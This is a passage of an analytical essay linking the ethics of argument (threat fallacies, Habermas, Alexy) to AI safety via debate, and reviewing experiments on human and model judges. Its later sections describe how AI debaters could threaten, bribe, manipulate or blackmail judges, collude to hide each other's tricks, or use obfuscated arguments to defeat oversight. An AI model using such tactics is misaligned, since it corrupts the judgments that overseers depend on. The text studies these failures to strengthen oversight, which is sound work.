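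Threats are also rude, so participants might have been marking the speakers down for bad manners. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the acceptable replies rude as well. They also found that participants judged fallacies more harshly in scientific discussions than in political ones, although both are formal settings where politeness should matter about equally. In a further study, 24 participants explained some of their ratings. Of the 170 explanations the researchers could interpret, 86 percent concerned the quality of the argument and 11 percent politeness. But that study was about personal attacks rather than threats, and another 118 answers were missing or too vague to classify.

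The couple in the bedroom dialogue are discussing joint property, which is partly a negotiation over how they will live. Participants may therefore have disliked the terms of the bargain without thinking that anyone had broken a rule of argument.

People reject threats so firmly that their use in arguments is puzzling. Van Eemeren and colleagues suspected that speakers disguise threats as friendly advice about something the speaker can't control. They gave 93 secondary school pupils 42 new dialogues. In one undisguised threat, an employee who wants a promotion mentions that he knows about his employer's creative tax returns. In a disguised one, a stage manager advises an actress to wear a costume she hates, because looking for another leading lady would be a nuisance.

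Pupils gave the undisguised threats an average of 2.81 and the disguised ones 4.39. Genuine advice, such as a passenger's remark that a speeding driver will get a ticket, averaged 5.74. In a second experiment with new dialogues, 128 older students gave the three categories averages of 2.74, 3.76 and 5.58 respectively. *For your own good* (2026) reports that a replication in China confirmed the original result.

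The disguise probably helps, but these numbers may overstate how much. Each kind of reply used different stories, and exposing someone's tax fraud seems nastier than recasting a part. Some participants may also have thought the stage manager was giving an honest warning, and they could have been right, judging by the words alone.

### Communicative and strategic action

Even perfect ratings would show only that people accept the freedom rule, not that they should accept it. Jürgen Habermas based his argument for a similar rule on what people do when they try to convince one another.

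In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Jürgen Habermas distinguished two ways of dealing with other people. A person acts strategically when she tries to get the result she wants by influencing their decisions, for instance with threats or rewards. She acts communicatively when she tries to reach an understanding with them and pursues her plans on that basis. Someone who speaks in order to reach an understanding claims at once that what she says is true, that she is entitled to say it, and that she means it. Her hearer may dispute any of these claims.

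Habermas gives the example of a professor who asks a seminar student for a glass of water. The student can object that the nearest tap is too far away, that he isn't the professor's servant, or that the professor only wants to embarrass him. The professor then has to answer the objection or drop the request. In a later essay, Habermas contrasted this with a bank robber who shouts "Hands up!" The cashier can't sensibly ask what entitles the robber to the money, because the robber is backing his demand with a gun instead of a justification.

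This distinguishes the inspector from the employer, which Stevenson's account could not do. If the engineer asks about a crack and the inspector can't explain it, the inspector's case for signing is weaker. The employer's threat works just as well even if he can't answer any question about the bridge. The employer and the robber both act strategically in the open. Habermas also described concealed strategic action, in which a speaker only appears to be seeking an understanding because he is deceiving others or himself. The contractor who rehearsed his tears would be an example of someone deceiving others.

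### Alexy's rules

When people disagree about one of these claims and want to settle it by argument, they enter what Habermas called a discourse. In a 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he adopted a set of rules for it from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Some require consistency, and one requires speakers to assert only what they really believe. The most important ones for pressure are these, in paraphrase:

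- Everyone who can speak and act may take part.
- Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express their attitudes, desires and needs.
- No coercion, inside or outside the discussion, may prevent a speaker from exercising these rights.

Coercion can happen inside a discussion, as when a chairman shouts down an engineer whenever she mentions cracks. Coercion from outside the discussion is harder to see because it may leave no trace in the minutes. The engineer's colleagues might listen politely and answer every point she makes, while she leaves out the worst measurement because she knows she would lose her job for reporting it.

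These rules go further than the freedom rule, which protects people already in the discussion but gives nobody a right to join it. They also allow a wide range of statements, including expressions of need. The contractor may tell everyone that he will be ruined, and the others may reply that this has no bearing on the welds.

Habermas argued that people accept such rules whenever they seriously try to convince someone. It sounds wrong to say that you *convinced* a friend by lying to her, and more natural to say that you talked her into something. Similarly, a group that has silenced some of its members can't sensibly claim to have convinced itself that a norm is justified. Anyone who argues for silencing people therefore relies on rules that he says he rejects.

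This is a good argument against lies and threats. It is less convincing as an argument for including everyone, because two engineers can surely convince each other about a weld without consulting the whole town. Habermas can answer that he was mainly concerned with norms, which apply to everybody, and it does seem odd to call a norm justified when some of the people it affects never had a chance to challenge it.

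### Real discussions and unequal power

No real discussion follows Alexy's rules completely. People run out of time, know too little, get tired and interrupt each other, and not everyone a decision affects can take part. Habermas replied that discourse, unlike chess, does not require people to follow its rules exactly. A player who moves a rook diagonally has stopped playing chess, but people can go on arguing when they fall well short of the ideal. They only have to assume that they come close enough, and institutions can help with this, as courts do when they give each side a turn to speak.

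The reply is reasonable, although it leaves open how close is close enough. It also explains why people reopen a question when they learn that someone kept quiet out of fear. If the conditions didn't matter, the discovery would be sad, but it wouldn't be a reason to reconsider the decision.

Unequal power is a more serious problem. Suppose nobody in the firm has ever threatened a junior engineer, but everyone has noticed that people who contradict the director don't get promoted, so the engineer says nothing at the meeting. The freedom rule doesn't obviously apply, because no one there has done anything to stop her from speaking. Alexy's rule about outside coercion might apply, but only if coercion is possible without a threat, which most philosophers who write about coercion would dispute.

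Nancy Fraser argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that asking people to talk as if they were equals usually benefits those with more power. She cited research showing that men interrupt women more than women interrupt men. Iris Marion Young added in a 1996 essay that the idea of reasoned debate favours people who have learned to speak in a confident, formal and unemotional way. She wanted to make more room for greeting, rhetoric and storytelling.

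Seyla Benhabib, who defends a version of Habermas's theory, replied to Young that these forms of speech have a place in everyday communication but can't be the language in which institutions justify laws, because citizens are entitled to reasons they can examine and share. Habermas answered critics of this kind in "Further Reflections on the Public Sphere" (1992) that excluded groups could use the standards of public debate to criticize their exclusion from it. Women who demanded a hearing could point out that a discussion supposedly open to everyone was closed to them.

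This is a strong defence of the rules as grounds for complaint. It helps less when nobody complains, since people who stay silent out of fear look much like people who agree. A firm can reduce the problem by having each engineer write down her opinion before the director gives his, but it would first have to suspect that people were afraid to speak.

### When bargaining is legitimate

Habermas didn't think all strategic action was illegitimate. If it were, most pay talks would be too. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he accepted that people with conflicting interests sometimes have no shared interest that argument could reveal. They may then bargain, using threats and promises. He required the compromise to be better for everyone than no agreement, with no one free riding or putting in more than they get out. Since the parties can't remove power from the process, the rules should give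 them an equal opportunity to pressure one another. Those rules must be justified in a way that everyone affected could accept in a discussion without threats.

The union in Stevenson's wage dispute may therefore threaten to strike, provided that the law also gives weaker unions a fair chance to do so. Two doctors who disagree about whether an illness is bacterial or neurological cannot settle the matter in this way. *Beliefs, Commitments, and Ad Baculum Arguments* uses their case to show that some disagreements allow no compromise. It also cites an example from Walton and Erik Krabbe in which a doctor gives her patient medical reasons to stop smoking and drinking, and he agrees to give up smoking if she allows him an occasional glass of wine. She has nothing to offer in return, because her permission would not change what wine does to his liver.

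If the engineer trades her certificate for a promotion, the deal fails Habermas's test even if she and her employer both want it. The test also requires drivers to accept rules that allow such trades, and they have good reason to refuse.

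## How AI debate works and which moves it rewards

The freedom rule and Alexy's rules are rules for how people should argue. AI debate relies less on rules than on a reward for winning. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who picks a winner, and the designers hope that honest argument will be the best way to win.

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018 for tasks that people can't check by themselves. Developers often train an AI system by having people rate its behaviour and adjusting the system to get higher ratings. That works for a simulated robot learning to do a backflip, since people who can't do a backflip can still recognize one. It works badly for a long structural calculation with a subtle mistake. A second system could point out the mistake, but an ordinary reader might not know whether the criticism was correct. So the first system answers the criticism, the second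 replies, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle.

### The debate game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each system gives an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which system won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so each system can do better only by raising its own chance of winning.

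Debate is a zero-sum game, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge needs instructions, and Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

Irving and colleagues call the two systems Alice and Bob, and use the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of objections and replies instead of listing everything about the two places. If Alice had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because Alice would have given up its first answer. People discussing a holiday can change their minds and learn from each other, but Irving and colleagues were interested in what happens after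 training, when both systems already use the best arguments they have.

The same AI model can play both sides by debating a copy of itself. After each game, the training process makes the winning moves more likely. Other researchers had already used this method, called self-play, to train very strong Go programs. It keeps the debaters evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. After training, users can take the answer from the second step and skip the debate. Developers can also save the judges' time by training another model to predict their verdicts and letting it decide most of the games.

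### Why lying might be harder

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say experiments will have to show where this is true. If it is true, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

Counting prime numbers shows how debate might expose a false claim. Suppose Alice says there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She then has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and claims five up to 10 and four from 11 to 20. The second figure is correct, so Bob challenges the first. Alice has to divide that half too, and claims three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the second figure, because 7 is the only prime between 6 and 10. Alice soon has to name another supposed prime, perhaps 9, and the judge can see that 9 is three times three. Alice can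 choose where to put the error, but if a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. For a range of a million numbers, about twenty halvings are enough to find the error, and the judge only has to add a few figures and check one number.

Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks a single proposed solution can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If the same judge hears a debate of suitable length in which both sides play perfectly, the debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took. Most computer scientists think PSPACE is much larger than NP.

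The judge in this proof is a fixed procedure that examines the statements and returns true or false. It cannot be threatened with losing a job, so the proof gives no assurance about judges who are open to that kind of pressure. The judge in the paper's first experiment was also a program, which guessed a handwritten digit from a few pixels. The debaters could choose misleading pixels to show it, but they could not frighten or bribe it.

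### A reward for the verdict

The reward that Irving and colleagues propose is about as broad as Stevenson's definition of a reason, though they don't discuss him. He counted any factual statement that a speaker expects to alter attitudes, and debate training reinforces any statement that helps to win the verdict, whether or not it should help. The reward also extends to flattery and well-chosen metaphors, which Stevenson would have called persuasion, and they earn as much as an argument if they win the verdict. But a debater earns nothing for a reason that fails to move anyone, which Stevenson would still call a reason, so the reward is narrower in that respect.

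The judge's instructions are supposed to prevent this, but they can affect training only through the judge's verdicts. If judges side slightly more often with a debater that mentions what happens to judges who make mistakes, training will make such remarks more common, so the systems can start making threats without anyone planning it.

Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both systems whenever both argued honestly. But the designers have no independent definition of honesty, so the systems could collude by telling consistent lies. The researchers concluded that debate needs opponents that are rewarded for exposing each other's lies.

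There is little direct discussion of debaters who threaten or bribe a judge. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, briefly raise the possibility among the limitations of their mathematical model. They point out that a debater needn't be able to carry out its threats or promises, as long as the judge believes it can. They don't work out the consequences, but a simple model of the judge's decision gives some idea of them.

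### A judge who expects a penalty

Suppose the engineer is judging a debate about whether her bridge is safe. Alice argues that it is safe (answer A) and Bob argues that it isn't (answer B). A correct verdict is worth 1 to her and an incorrect one 0, and she thinks A is correct with probability *p*. Choosing A is then worth *p* and choosing B is worth 1 − *p*, so she chooses A if *p* is more than 0.5.

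Now Alice tells her that if she chooses B, it will send her employer some embarrassing messages. She believes this, and the prospect is worth −*c* to her. Choosing B is now worth only 1 − *p* − *c*, so she chooses A whenever

*p* > (1 − *c*)/2.

If *c* is 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Suppose *p* is 0.35. Before the threat, B was worth 0.65 to her and A 0.35, so she would have chosen B. After it, B is worth 0.25, so she chooses A. She still thinks the bridge is probably unsafe, but Alice wins the game.

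A bribe worth 0.4 for choosing A would have the same effect. But a fine for any incorrect verdict would leave the threshold at 0.5, because it would penalize mistakes in both directions equally. Such a fine works like the regulator's penalty for false certificates.

Bob can counter bad evidence by showing what is wrong with it. Suppose that instead of threatening the judge, Alice had cited a load test whose result is three times as likely on a safe bridge as on an unsafe one. This would raise the judge's *p* from 0.35 to about 0.62, and she would choose A because she now believed it. If Bob then showed that the test came from another bridge, *p* would return to 0.35 and she would choose B.

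If Bob also points out that the embarrassing messages have nothing to do with the welds, neither *p* nor *c* changes, because the engineer already knew that. To win, Bob has to bring *p* below 0.3, which would take further evidence about 1.26 times as likely if the bridge is unsafe as if it is safe. If *c* were 0.9, the threshold would be 0.05 and the evidence would have to be about ten times as likely. If *c* were 1 or more, no evidence short of certainty would be enough.

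Bob might do better by casting doubt on whether Alice can carry out the threat. Suppose the harm would be worth −0.8 and the engineer thinks there is an even chance that Alice can cause it, so that *c* is 0.4. If Bob persuades the engineer that the chance is only one in five, *c* falls to 0.16 and the threshold rises to 0.42, so the engineer chooses B again. This works well if Alice is bluffing, but if she does have the messages, an honest Bob would have to confirm it.

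Bob can only respond by threatening the judge with an equal penalty for choosing A. The threshold then returns to 0.5 and she gives the correct verdict, but only because the two threats happen to cancel out. Training would favour whichever debater was better at frightening her.

Even if lying is harder than refuting a lie, this gives little protection against threats, which needn't contain lies. The damage would also outlast the debates. If threats decide the verdict whichever answer a system gives, systems gain nothing by answering correctly. A user who later asks one of them about a bridge may then get a wrong answer without ever seeing a threat. Replacing the engineer with a model that predicts her verdicts wouldn't help, because an accurate model would also predict the verdicts she gave when she yielded to threats.

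### The safeguards in the original proposal

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if the outcome then fails to answer the original question. One exposed flaw should be enough to lose. They think human judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker point was misleading, a judge might still side with Bob because of the emotional one.

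They also worried about "mind hacking", in which a very capable system uses text alone to get a person to do something dangerous. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to do this, so they proposed keeping statements short. An attempt would then take several turns, and the other debater could win by pointing it out. This is sensible if mind hacking requires a long and subtle conversation. It does less to prevent threats, because a threat can be as short as "Choose B and I'll tell your employer."

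Another safeguard is for the judge to give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the opposite score, instead of just naming a winner. When debaters can only win or lose, one that is losing has every reason to gamble, perhaps on a misleading claim that usually fails. With graded scores, a gamble that lowers Alice's average score no longer helps her.

Irving and colleagues worried that human judges tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe. Debaters would learn to influence this tendency, which would help if it were easier to reduce than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise. A judge might also fail to follow a debate as a whole even if she could check each step. They suggested using several judges and a majority vote, selecting or training better judges, and finding out which questions people judge badly. They were more concerned about successful lies than honest ignorance,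 and wanted the judge to reward a system that admits it doesn't know, provided that it can defend the admission.

### Cross-examination

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), a 2020 progress report from a team at OpenAI, describes tests of the method with people as the debaters. One person defended the correct answer to a physics puzzle and another defended a wrong answer. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when an ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

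Their early debates were free exchanges of text, which didn't work reliably even when clever judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand questions, or answered them with other questions. Some broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made a series of true statements about the parts. So the team made the debaters choose one disputed claim and argue only about that in the next round, then about one part of that claim, and so on. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrowest claim.

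This made it harder to change the subject but easier to exploit ambiguous words. In one debate about a melting iceberg, a debater argued that the iceberg sinks lower when its trapped air escapes, that its displacement therefore increases, and that the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, that would follow, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could defend whichever step was challenged by switching to the meaning that supported it.

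Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with this. When a debater makes a claim, the experimenters save a copy of the debater at that moment. The opponent can later ask the copy what the claim meant, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack. A dishonest debater must therefore either settle on one meaning, which exposes the flaw, or give answers that contradict each other. Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team devised substitutes, such as questioning a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

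They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest. A debater caught lying or misleading the judge should lose at once, and it is easier to decide whether a debater has done that than whose arguments are stronger overall.

Other papers change the method further. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the experimenters choose which answer each debater defends, and the judge can question the debaters between turns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training with a language model as the judge. Such a judge's verdicts still depend on whatever text happens to influence them, even though the judge has no financial interest to protect.

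### Arguments too large to check

Barnes and colleagues left open the problem of a dishonest debater who makes a very large argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may be sure the mistake exists but unable to find it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this an obfuscated argument. Neither debater has the computing power to find the mistake, so the dishonest one needn't know where it is either.

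For example, mathematicians can prove that some large numbers are not prime without being able to find their factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that one of these numbers has no prime factor below a certain point and none above it, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If a similar argument had a thousand steps and one mistake, a judge who checked twenty steps at random would have only a 2 percent chance of finding it. Correct arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can claim that they contain a mistake too.

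Kovařík and Carey show that a debate can go badly wrong even when every statement is true and the judge can verify each one. In their model, each debater can reveal a fixed number of facts. The debate reaches the right answer if that answer depends on no more facts than one debater can reveal, but if it depends on even one more, the outcome can be completely wrong.

For instance, suppose that a bridge is safe only if all forty of its welds are sound, and that each debater may report on twenty. If they are all sound, Alice can show the engineer only half of them, while Bob reports on the paint instead. If the engineer thinks each weld independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound, she will put the chance that the other twenty are all sound at about 36 percent and wrongly decide that the bridge is unsafe. She would do better to ask why Bob hadn't shown her a bad weld. But the judge in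 the model treats the facts as if nobody had selected them, much as the engineer did when an inspector showed her five good welds out of forty.

### What the 2025 sketch assumes about judges

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, who all work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage it. They would have to show four things:

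- Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
- Debaters that play this well give correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate low.
- The remaining errors are too few to cause unacceptable harm in that setting.

They don't claim to have established all this. They say that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

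One version of debate deals with obfuscated arguments by having one debater break its answer into smaller claims while the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The second debater doesn't automatically lose if it can't find a mistake. This method assumes that small changes in these probabilities won't change the final answer. If they would, the method gives no answer.

The second claim on their list depends heavily on the judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over many debates, so they worry mainly about systematic ones, such as those caused by claims that play on people's biases or emotions. They suggest holding trial debates on questions with known answers to measure how often judges are wrong, and letting debaters block kinds of claims that people tend to misjudge. They expect reliable human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case to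 establish. It helps that their system works only on AI research questions and avoids value judgments, where they think emotional bias would be more common.

A judge who gives in to threats makes a systematic mistake, because her verdicts shift towards whoever threatens her. Trial debates wouldn't reveal this unless some debaters made threats. She might get every practice question right and still give in when she had something to lose. Buhl and colleagues mention the danger of an AI adviser blackmailing the researchers who use it, perhaps to gain more freedom of action, but they don't apply the idea to a debater and its judge.

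### Honesty or a contest in manipulation

Sceptics doubt that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining difficult truths to a judge. They expect each side to manipulate her as well as it can. Defenders of debate admit they aren't sure which will happen. But they think it helps to argue about one narrow claim at a time, because a debater can then lose over a single manipulative move and can't hide it among many good arguments.

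This is a reasonable answer to tricks that a judge can recognize once someone points them out. But the judge must also be free to act on what she sees, and the engineer isn't if Alice has her messages. Judges may also miss many of the tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical tricks shifted people's verdicts even though the other side could reply, and that few people could tell which side had used them.

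The debaters might also agree not to expose each other's tricks. Buhl and colleagues hope to rule this out by showing that neither debater is passing up large rewards, as it would be if it could win by exposing its opponent but stayed silent. They don't yet know how to show this reliably, and the argument works only if exposing a trick wins the debate.

Kovařík and Carey suggest letting the debaters hold a separate debate about whether one of them is arguing fairly. They warn that this could be harder to judge than the original question. Their warning seems right for subtle framing, but much less so for an open threat.

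### Instructions for a judge

The ways of distinguishing evidence from pressure in earlier sections could each become an instruction:

- **Content.** Count only what bears on which answer is correct.
- **Control.** Disregard any consequence that a debater attaches to your verdict in order to influence it, and decide against that debater.
- **Fittingness.** If a statement moves you, ask which relevant facts justify the feeling and whether they justify so much of it.
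- **Freedom.** Decide against a debater that prevents the other from making a claim or questioning one.

The checklist that Liu and colleagues propose for judges mostly concerns content. Judges would check whether the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and whether each side has answered the other's objections, but none of these checks would prompt them to notice that they were afraid.

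An opponent can often prove a breach of the content instruction by quoting the irrelevant statement. Debate also works better than a lone inspector when someone has selected the evidence. If Alice shows the engineer five good welds and Bob has the results for all forty, Bob can show the engineer the failures. But for this to work, both debaters need the same information and enough turns to present it.

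When a debate is about what to do, a threatened consequence can be relevant, as the mayor's threat to the library budget was. Only the control instruction excludes a relevant threat, so the content instruction isn't enough. Bob can prove that Alice made an open threat by quoting it, and he doesn't have to show that she could carry it out.

A veiled threat is harder to prove. Suppose Alice remarks that engineers who reject sound bridges tend to regret it. Bob could cross-examine an earlier copy of Alice, asking whether it would do anything to an engineer who rejected this bridge. A contradictory answer would help Bob, but a consistent denial might only mean that Alice lies consistently. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which debaters can also inspect each other's internal workings and win by presenting evidence of problematic thinking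 there. If such tools worked, they might show whether Alice meant her remark as a threat or a warning.

When a debater appeals to emotion, the opponent can more easily show that the feeling has the wrong object than that it is too strong. Bob can prove that Alice's photographs show a bridge of a different design. If the design is the same, Bob can say how many such bridges have collapsed, but the engineer still has to decide how frightened to be. Telling her that her fear is excessive may not reduce it.

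A breach of the freedom instruction during the debate usually leaves a trace, such as a question that Alice never answered. But there may be no trace if Alice has some hold over Bob outside the debate. The engineer would see only that Bob didn't object, and under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, the engineer could take a claim to be true because both debaters accepted it.

An open threat is the easiest breach to demonstrate, but demonstrating it may help the least, because the engineer already understood the threat when she read it. If she follows her instructions and decides for Bob, she still suffers the penalty. Suppose a supervisor reads the debates and penalizes her by *s* whenever she decides for a debater that threatened her. The threshold becomes (1 − *c* + *s*)/2, which returns to 0.5 if *s* equals *c*. But the supervisor would then also be using fear to influence her, and would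 have to know how much she feared Alice to set *s* correctly.

It would be kinder, and probably more effective, to let the supervisor cancel the debate and penalize Alice without asking the engineer for a verdict. The engineer would still have reason to fear what Alice might do with the messages, so the designers should also keep the judges' identities and private information from the debaters.

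## What experiments show about judges, persuasion and pressure

The engineer who judges a debate under threat is imaginary, but researchers have run many experiments with real judges, both people and language models. Before researchers can count manipulative moves, they have to define them. AI companies have to do the same when they write rules for their own systems, and the definitions differ a good deal.

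### How researchers and developers draw the line

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, most of whom work at Google DeepMind) uses "persuasion" in roughly its everyday sense, for any influence that aims to change what someone believes or does. It distinguishes two kinds, rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion has open goals and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it works only if the evidence survives the hearer's scrutiny. A manipulator deliberately bypasses or weakens the hearer's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion as something separate, a forced restriction of someone's choices.

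This combines the bypassing and trickery accounts of manipulation. It is a sensible basis for counting what a chatbot does in a conversation, but it mostly leaves out pressure. The brother who openly blackmails the engineer hasn't misled her, and he may not have clouded her reasoning. Gorin's candidate, who argues well for popular policies and hides her real priorities, fits neither definition. She isn't using rational persuasion, because her goals aren't open, but the voters still reason well about what she tells them.

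Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails. They describe the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting manipulative techniques only when these cause significant harm or are likely to. A regulator may need this narrower rule because it has to prove a case, but an engineer who recognizes that a report is forged still has a legitimate complaint against the forger.

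*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats coercion as a separate category of influence between AI agents. An agent persuades another by supplying information, arguments or framings, deceives it by supplying falsehoods, and coerces it by threatening and imposing costs. This definition of coercion follows the tradition that began with Nozick, in which a threat works by making one of the victim's options worse. It is simpler than most philosophical versions because it includes no baseline and doesn't depend on whether the victim had an acceptable alternative. A regulator's fine for false certificates would therefore count as coercion. The director's offer of promotion would not, because it imposes no cost, and it doesn't clearly fit under persuasion or deception either.

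Their category of persuasion includes social pressure as well as rational argument, as long as the agent tells no lies and makes no threats. The contractor's tears would probably count as persuasion, and so might showing only five true weld results picked from forty.

Developers' own rules are less systematic but sometimes cover more. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude by default never to "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", whatever instructions a business gives it. The examples are false urgency, exploiting emotions, threats and dishonest persuasion techniques. Because the list counts threats as manipulation, it covers pressure as well as trickery. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes another passage that treats being non-manipulative as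 part of honesty, which is closer to the trickery account.

The rule against exploiting emotions presumably allows Claude to tell a frightening truth to someone who ought to be frightened. But applying the rule requires knowing when an appeal becomes exploitation, and the fittingness test would be one way to decide. The phrase about users' own interests also limits the rule. An offer of promotion might serve the engineer's interests while endangering drivers, so the rule would not obviously exclude it. Anthropic deals with serious harm to third parties separately.

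Writing down a norm does not guarantee that it will be followed. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland, who works at Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard panel that he would not claim Claude always follows the constitution.

### Debates with people as judges

In a 2022 experiment, short debates about long reading passages did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with a debate than with a consultant, a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions. Consultancy has since become the usual baseline because it resembles the ordinary situation in which one system gives an answer and a person rates it.

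Two papers from 2024 gave conflicting impressions of debate between language models. Akbir Khan and colleagues again hid the text from the judge, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. Zachary Kenton and colleagues also tested cases without hidden text, where debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is useful but differs from helping a judge assess an argument she can already see in full.

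*AI safety via debate* depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Khan's result supports that claim. If persuasive skill helped honest and dishonest debaters equally, accuracy should have stayed roughly the same when both became more skilful, but it rose. However, these debaters were arguing about what a text said, and a debater with some other leverage over the judge would have had less need to quote it.

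More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which many people hold firm views. Human judges became 6.9 percent more accurate after a debate and 1.3 percent less accurate after a consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know much about, and for each one they recruited roughly as many judges with a correct general belief as with a mistaken one. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed is likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s only supported exploratory research on them, when it actually restricted an existing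 market.

Each judge chose between two statements of this kind and rated her confidence. She then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The results of the main comparisons follow.

| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
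| Debate, then a question about a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with judges' votes combined and weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the changes in the table, only the gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant. The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker than it looks. The judges who read a debate happened to start well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve. Afterwards they scored about nine percentage points higher than the consultancy group, but the percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, so that gap could be due to chance.

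Even if the benefit is real, more than four in ten judges were wrong after reading a debate. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time. Keeping only the verdicts of confident judges helps somewhat. Across the debate and group experiments, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up about a quarter of the sample.

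Combining votes helped more than discussion did. When judges discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. The researchers combined the votes afterwards from answers that people had already given, so those voters had no chance to pressure one another.

All these figures record the judges' verdicts, but there is little reason to think the verdicts differ much from the judges' beliefs, because nobody stood to lose anything by choosing either statement. The debaters didn't know what the judges believed, and they had no realistic means of threatening or bribing them, since the judges only read finished debates. The third row of the table partly tests whether the judges believed their verdicts. A judge who now believed that supersonic airliners had existed would have reason to do better on a later question about a supersonic accident, while one who had merely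 picked the winner of a debate about American policy would have no particular reason to. The judges did slightly better than chance, but not by enough to settle whether their verdicts reflected their beliefs.

Debate may also help less when the judge expects the system to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people oversaw an AI system that was usually but not always correct. It was surprisingly hard to give them help that worked better than just showing them the system's answer.

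### Debates with models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like language models to do most of the judging. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to several models weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, although that drop could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse with a consultant.

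These models could already answer most of the questions correctly. To make some of them imitate mistaken judges, the researchers instructed them to hold a false general belief about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered only 13.1 percent of the questions correctly before the debate and 8.1 percent after it. It seems to have drawn arguments for its assigned view from the debate. But a model following such an instruction may not resemble a person who is sincerely wrong. Its verdicts may reflect how well it follows the instruction, and its accuracy might fall because a debate makes its assigned role clearer.

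In further tests, panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. Two copies started with one general belief and the third with the opposite one. Judges who disagreed with their panel's majority after the debate changed their answer during the discussion 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, 53.8 percent of the minority judges gave way.

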